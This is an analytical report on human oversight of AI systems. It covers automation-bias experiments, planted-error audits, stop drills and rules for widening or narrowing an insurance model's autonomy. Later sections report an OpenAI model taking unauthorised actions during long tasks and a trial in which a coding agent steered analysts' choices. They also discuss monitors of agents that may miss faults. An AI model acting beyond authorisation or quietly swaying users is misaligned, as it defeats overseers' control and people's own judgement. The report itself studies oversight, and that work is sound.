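Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

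The gap on the three faulty cases was probably larger than the overall gap, because the scores also include three cases where both groups got unaltered advice. But the comparison group had good advice throughout, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than deference to errors. All the doctors in the trial were trained, so it can't show how much the training helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that junior staff agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

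*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. A second handler's opinion could therefore mislead a reviewer just as the model's can, especially if she sees it before forming her own view.

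The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that supposedly came from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A planted-error test should therefore use the handlers' real screen and require as many clicks as an override normally takes.

Some experiments find little automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One sample switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine that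 did, the studies that also tested experts this way found much weaker effects, and many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

Wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists reading mammograms, even though they were experts at a familiar task. Results vary so much that an office can't assume its own reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in someone else's experiment.

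### Overseers and biased recommendations

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents an AI's recommendations from leading to discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

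Some professionals decided without AI, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias didn't fall. With the generic AI, people discriminated against women and Italians. They were no less likely to follow this AI than the fair one.

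Even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI's bias still influenced their choices, so frequent overrides don't prove that oversight is good.

The professionals' pay depended on their performance, which gave them a reason to put it before fairness. The experiment therefore can't show what reviewers would do if their employer told them to correct unfair recommendations and rewarded them for it. But ordinary workplaces may be more like the experiment than like that case. In follow-up interviews, participants said their role was to represent their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

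Oversight reduced bias in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommended candidates. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters had selected from them. That was still below the 0.813 scored by recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves.

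*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine by researchers in this field, argues that the law should require tests of oversight because oversight works only in some cases. Child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, but in the researchers' own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

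### Drills for stopping and handing over

A stop drill should begin with a simulated fault, so that it also tests how quickly anyone notices. The tester could send duplicate bills through a test account during an evening shift and record when the alert appears, when the team leader notices it, when she orders the stop and when the last payment goes out. Afterwards, the office checks whether urgent claims reached a handler while payments were off.

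The drill should include the restart, since a hurried one could trigger the same fault again. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that a system should resume after a safety stop only when an accountable person authorises it. Nobody has tested this rule, but the office could easily adopt it. Quarterly drills may overstate how well the team leader catches real faults if those happen once in five years, because the drills will make the leader more used to looking for them.

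The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person, because it may not detect that they are unusual. Even when the system does hand over, the person may not be ready. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone, and investigators found that Uber's system did too little to keep her attentive.

To test the first part, the office could submit files that the model ought to pass on, such as an invoice that contradicts the claim form or a photograph of a cracked supporting wall, and count how many reach a handler. To test the second, it could switch the model off for a day on water damage claims. About 120 of these arrive each working day. If each takes 20 minutes without the model, they need 40 hours in total, but four handlers have only 30. The drill would show how long claims take by hand, and whether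 anyone knows which ones can wait.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors could check oversight under the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, they might check whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers would monitor the system for a set time, and auditors would measure whether the reviewers detect errors, step in when necessary and override correctly.

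| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High, and it needs people who know how to run studies |
| Comparison | Easy, if every organisation answers the same questions | Difficult, because tasks and errors differ |
| Evidence that oversight works | Weak | Direct, for the people and conditions in the test |
| Main gap | No list can cover every relevant skill and working condition | Results may not transfer to another setting |

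Neither method establishes how often to repeat the check, even though a new model or new staff could make an empirical result out of date. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Small firms would have particular trouble knowing whether they comply.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That could miss the offices that most need testing, because an office whose handlers approve everything can still get a clear result on the checklist. It would be better to require an empirical test wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone, whatever the checklist shows.

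The test need not take too much staff time. If each planted claim takes 20 minutes to prepare and six to review, 300 claims would take 130 hours over nine months. The handlers spend 3,600 hours on review in that time, so the test would add less than 4%. Water-damage files would take longer, but a hospital or an airline would find the test far harder to run than an insurer with a store of closed claims.

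Some errors are hard to plant because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that nobody can judge whether automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what it would have been without the bias. In hiring, for example, the reviewer and the system's provider may define fairness differently. The claims office could plant only errors its experts agree on, but then it would test only the clear cases. To look for unfair treatment, it could also give handlers pairs of claims that differ only in the policyholder's name and check whether the decisions differ.

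### The ethics of planted errors

AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments because a planted error deceives the reviewer and could harm a policyholder if it took effect outside the test. The office can serve the purpose of that limit by using copies of closed claims, with names and contact details changed, and preventing them from triggering payments or letters. Handlers would still see the copies in their usual queue. If the software can't guarantee that separation, the office should use a separate test system and accept a less realistic test.

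Phone numbers in a planted file should reach the tester, because a conscientious handler may call the plumber or the policyholder. The tester can then play the person being called or end the test for that file. A call to a real policyholder about a burst pipe from two years ago would at least confuse them.

The works council should agree to the tests in advance, including how often they happen and who sees the results. The office should report results for the team and keep them out of appraisals. 25 errors are too few to rank individual handlers, and handlers who fear a bad appraisal may start changing every doubtful proposal. Afterwards, each handler should see which errors she missed and how she could have spotted them.

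Test files must not push real claims back in the queue. The extra files take up reviewers' time, so the office should pause the test if urgent claims start to wait. It should run the high-workload test in weeks that are already busy instead of cutting staff to raise the workload. If the checks find a real error in a live claim, someone must correct it the same day, even if doing so reveals the test.

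## Widening or narrowing autonomy after launch

A team that catches 75 of 100 planted errors in March may catch far fewer in September, even if the requirement stays the same. The March result applies only to the model version, mix of claims, reviewers and permissions at the time, and all of these change in use.

When a supplier's update raises the model's confidence scores, more claims clear the handover threshold and the model settles more of them alone, although nobody decided that it should. The claims change too, for instance when garages start billing for recalibrating the cameras behind windscreens and the model has seen few such bills. Meanwhile, handlers learn which proposals are nearly always right and stop reading them closely, which is sensible until the model or the claims change.

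Permissions accumulate because people grant them one at a time. Suppose the office raises the limit for automatic payments from £400 to £600, then lets the model email garages about missing invoices, and then lets it update repairers' bank details. Each change saves some work and looks harmless. Together, they let the model pay up to £600 into an account whose details it took from an email. The office should keep one list of everything the model may do, give each permission an expiry date, and have someone assess the whole list whenever it grows.

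An organisation may also lose the reviewers it planned for. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a member of Congress complained that staff cuts had affected 2,700 claims examiners while automated tools spread, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*. A VA official replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Both can be right, because an agency can have an employee make every decision but allow less time for each one.

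### Signals to monitor

The claims office could follow seven signals:

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | How much the model settles alone, and whether that share has crept up | Whether those decisions are right |
| Errors in a random sample of automated claims | The error rate for each type of claim, with a margin of error | Very rare disasters, or faults that the checker also misses |
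| Overrides by type of claim | Where handlers and the model disagree | Who was right |
| Time per review | Whether reviews have become too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a long review was a careful one |
| Interruptions, such as cancelled payments and halted runs | That people are watching and can step in | How many faults they let pass |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody in the office thought to look for | Harm to people who stay silent, and mistaken payments that recipients keep |
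| Successful appeals | Particular wrong decisions and their causes | The overall error rate, or recent errors, since appeals take time |

Only the random sample gives an error rate for claims that nobody reviewed, so it should be the last thing the office cuts when time is short. The checker also needs a broad definition of an error. VA OIG (2026), the VA's inspector general, examined about 8,100 decisions on benefits for veterans' survivors, all made by software that applied fixed rules to scanned documents. The evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. An auditor who checked only whether the right people got money would have missed most of these faults. WFDD (2026), a US public radio station, describes a case in which the system confused hypertension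 with pulmonary hypertension, a different disease. With fixed rules, each fault also recurs until somebody corrects the rule.

Overrides also need to be audited. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) found that VA claims processors overrode software that warns them about possible mistakes about 50,800 times in six months of 2024. VA OIG estimates that 9,900 of these were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. It blames unclear guidance on what counts as a valid override and a lack of regular quality reviews, which would have given processors feedback.

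Appeals can be hard to interpret. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the VA counted about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in the 2021 fiscal year and 329,000 in 2026. Between those years, the VA introduced and expanded a tool that gathers and summarises evidence. It denies that the tool causes errors, and a senior official testified that accuracy was improving. The totals aren't enough to tell whether the tool is responsible, because they also depend on how many veterans contest a decision and on everything else that changed in five years. Comparing random samples of similar claims handled with and without the tool would provide much better evidence.

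The same problem arises when software does the monitoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, and people received about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures help a company plan how many human reviewers it needs. But a low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses it when they do. Someone therefore also has to read a random sample of what the monitors let through.

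### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' supervision of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

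Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets this as a better way of supervising. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Surveys of developers fit this account. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred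 check-ins at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that developers start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, which measuring approvals and interruptions would miss. But people who have stopped paying attention may still say in a survey that they intervene when needed.

The other reading is that users grow complacent. Even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the finding as more freedom without much more intervention. Many interruptions also aren't about catching mistakes. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In at least 36%, the agent was slow or excessive, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, or the requirements had changed. If the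 same shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

A later randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), gives some support to the worry about complacency. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly told the agent which of two reasonable options to favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation was more their own judgement than the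 agent's. Both options were defensible, so the trial can't show that analysts overlook errors. It does show that agents can influence users in a way that counting interruptions would not detect, because users who have been persuaded have no reason to interrupt.

The February figures fit either reading. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and auto-approval may rise partly because the default setting starts everyone on manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed, even in their first sessions, from those who gave up after ten. Anthropic studied its own product and has a commercial interest in customers trusting it with longer tasks. Its model, Claude, classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

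To tell whether users are supervising better or becoming complacent, researchers would need to know which turns contained a fault. They could plant harmless faults in tasks of equal difficulty, follow the same users for several months, and record the share of faults that users stop before they take effect. If supervision is improving, that share should hold steady or rise as auto-approval rises. If users are becoming complacent, it should fall, even if total interruptions grow. Randomly assigning the default setting would show how much of the change is due to the product's design. Anthropic's earlier experiment on approval fatigue can't distinguish better supervision from complacency because it compared prompts only within single sessions.

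Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. That may be right for code, which developers can test before they release it, but that doesn't mean it's right for refusing an insurance claim. The company notes that the shift away from approvals may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### When to widen

The claims office needs a rule for giving the model more autonomy that doesn't depend on how comfortable the staff feel. It could use this one:

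1. Consider one type of claim at a time, and fix the sample size and the date before looking at any results.
2. Widen only if the top of the 95% interval for the model's error rate is below the break-even rate.
3. Don't widen if the sample contains any error of a kind that the responsible executive has ruled out.
4. Keep sampling afterwards, and set a date when the permission ends unless she renews it.

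Windscreen bills between £400 and £600 are a good candidate for wider autonomy. Suppose 800 arrive each month and a handler still approves every payment. An experienced colleague takes a random sample of 400 of the model's proposals to pay and works out the right answer for each. She compares her answers with the model's proposals rather than the office's final decisions, because those decisions include the handlers' corrections.

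She finds five errors, a rate of 1.25%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 2.9%. The whole interval is below 3.2%, the rate under which review adds more errors than it removes, so the office can let the model make these payments alone. With six errors, the top of the interval would have been just above 3.2%, and handlers would have kept approving the payments.

At an error rate of 1.25%, there would be ten errors in the month's 800 claims. Reviewers would leave four of them uncorrected and add about 16 by changing correct proposals, so ending review would avoid about ten wrong decisions and save 40 hours. Even at an error rate of 2.9%, the office would make about 23 errors without review and 25 with it.

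The permission covers only these windscreen bills. The same result would not justify letting the model refuse claims, where the break-even rate was 0.6% and the office wants a person to decide anyway. The permission also depends on how many errors the handlers catch. If the next planted-error test shows that they catch 75%, the break-even rate for windscreen bills falls to 2.6%, and five errors in 400 are no longer few enough.

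Fixing the test date in advance matters because a manager who keeps testing will eventually get a passing result by chance. If the true error rate were exactly at break-even, a single sample of 400 would pass about 1% of the time. If she drew a new sample every month and widened the system's autonomy at the first pass, the chance of passing within a year would be about 12%.

Widening autonomy can also change the claims themselves, because some garages may start charging £595 once they notice that nobody questions bills under £600. The office should continue to check 100 payments below the limit each month, which takes about five of the 40 hours it saved, and watch for bills bunching just under £600. The permission could end after six months unless the executive renews it.

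### When to narrow

The duty team leader should be able to reduce the model's autonomy the same day, without waiting for a meeting. For the new windscreen payments, any of these would be enough:

- The model makes a single error of a kind that the executive has ruled out.
- The monthly sample of 100 contains four or more errors.
- Someone changes the model, its tools or the policy wording, and nobody has tested the change on these claims.
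- A stop drill fails, or a month passes without a sample.

If the error rate stayed at 1.25%, a sample of 100 would contain four or more errors by chance in about one month in 27. If the rate rose to 5%, that would happen in about three months in four. The office could catch more of these increases by checking more claims or by reacting to three errors, but reacting to three would cause more false alarms.

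At 5%, ordinary review would prevent only about nine errors a month. The better reason to act at once is that an unexpected rise means something has changed, and nobody yet knows what changed or how much worse it could get. The team leader should hold the payments while an analyst looks for the cause, and someone should recheck those sent since the last good sample.

Narrowing autonomy also requires people who can take the work back. If a fault affected all 7,400 windscreen claims, reviewing them would take 370 hours a month, almost all the review time the office's four handlers have. Ford had a similar problem after relying too heavily on automated quality checks. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the company had to find 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, to put back on quality work. The claims office could agree in advance which staff it can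 borrow and which payments can wait.

Managers can avoid a rule that narrows a system's autonomy by relabelling the system. The US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that didn't meet its minimum practices by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the Department of Homeland Security updated its public inventory months late. For one border-control app, the department changed the label from high-impact to not high-impact, gave no justification, and deleted the earlier entries on risk management. The new label may be correct, but outsiders can't check it. The claims office should require a written reason for any such change, from someone who doesn't have to meet a target for the automation rate.

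### Organisations that cut back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls, as NDTV's *AI Could Not Replace Humans* recounts. The bot then failed to handle calls properly, call volumes rose, and the bank reversed the cuts. The bank admitted that it should have assessed its staffing needs more thoroughly, according to tportal's *Povratak otpisanih*, which relays reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Neither report mentions the bank switching off the bot. A fall in calls to staff was a poor basis for the cuts, because customers can give up without getting an answer.

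In March 2026, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. The requirement followed several outages, including one that took Amazon's shopping site down for nearly six hours. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* bases its account on the Financial Times, which had seen an internal email and a briefing that listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as one contributing factor. Amazon already had ordinary code review, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* identifies the separate approval for AI-assisted changes as the new part.

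PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that AI tools played a part in only some of the incidents. A later fall in outages therefore wouldn't by itself show that the approvals worked. The rule also gives senior engineers more to review at a company that has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, though Amazon denies that the job cuts caused more disruptions. Amazon could test the rule by recording how long senior engineers spend on each change, how many they reject, and how many faulty changes still get through.

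OpenAI temporarily withdrew all access to an internal AI model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model had taken actions that its users had not authorised. Earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable when the result is not. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

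Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Nobody outside OpenAI checked this account, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

The claims office could bring its model back in a similar way. After repairing a fault, it could run the affected claims through the model again, then allow automatic payments up to £100 while handlers approve the rest. It should also draw a fresh sample of 400 before restoring the £600 limit, because the rerun covers only the faults the office already knows about.
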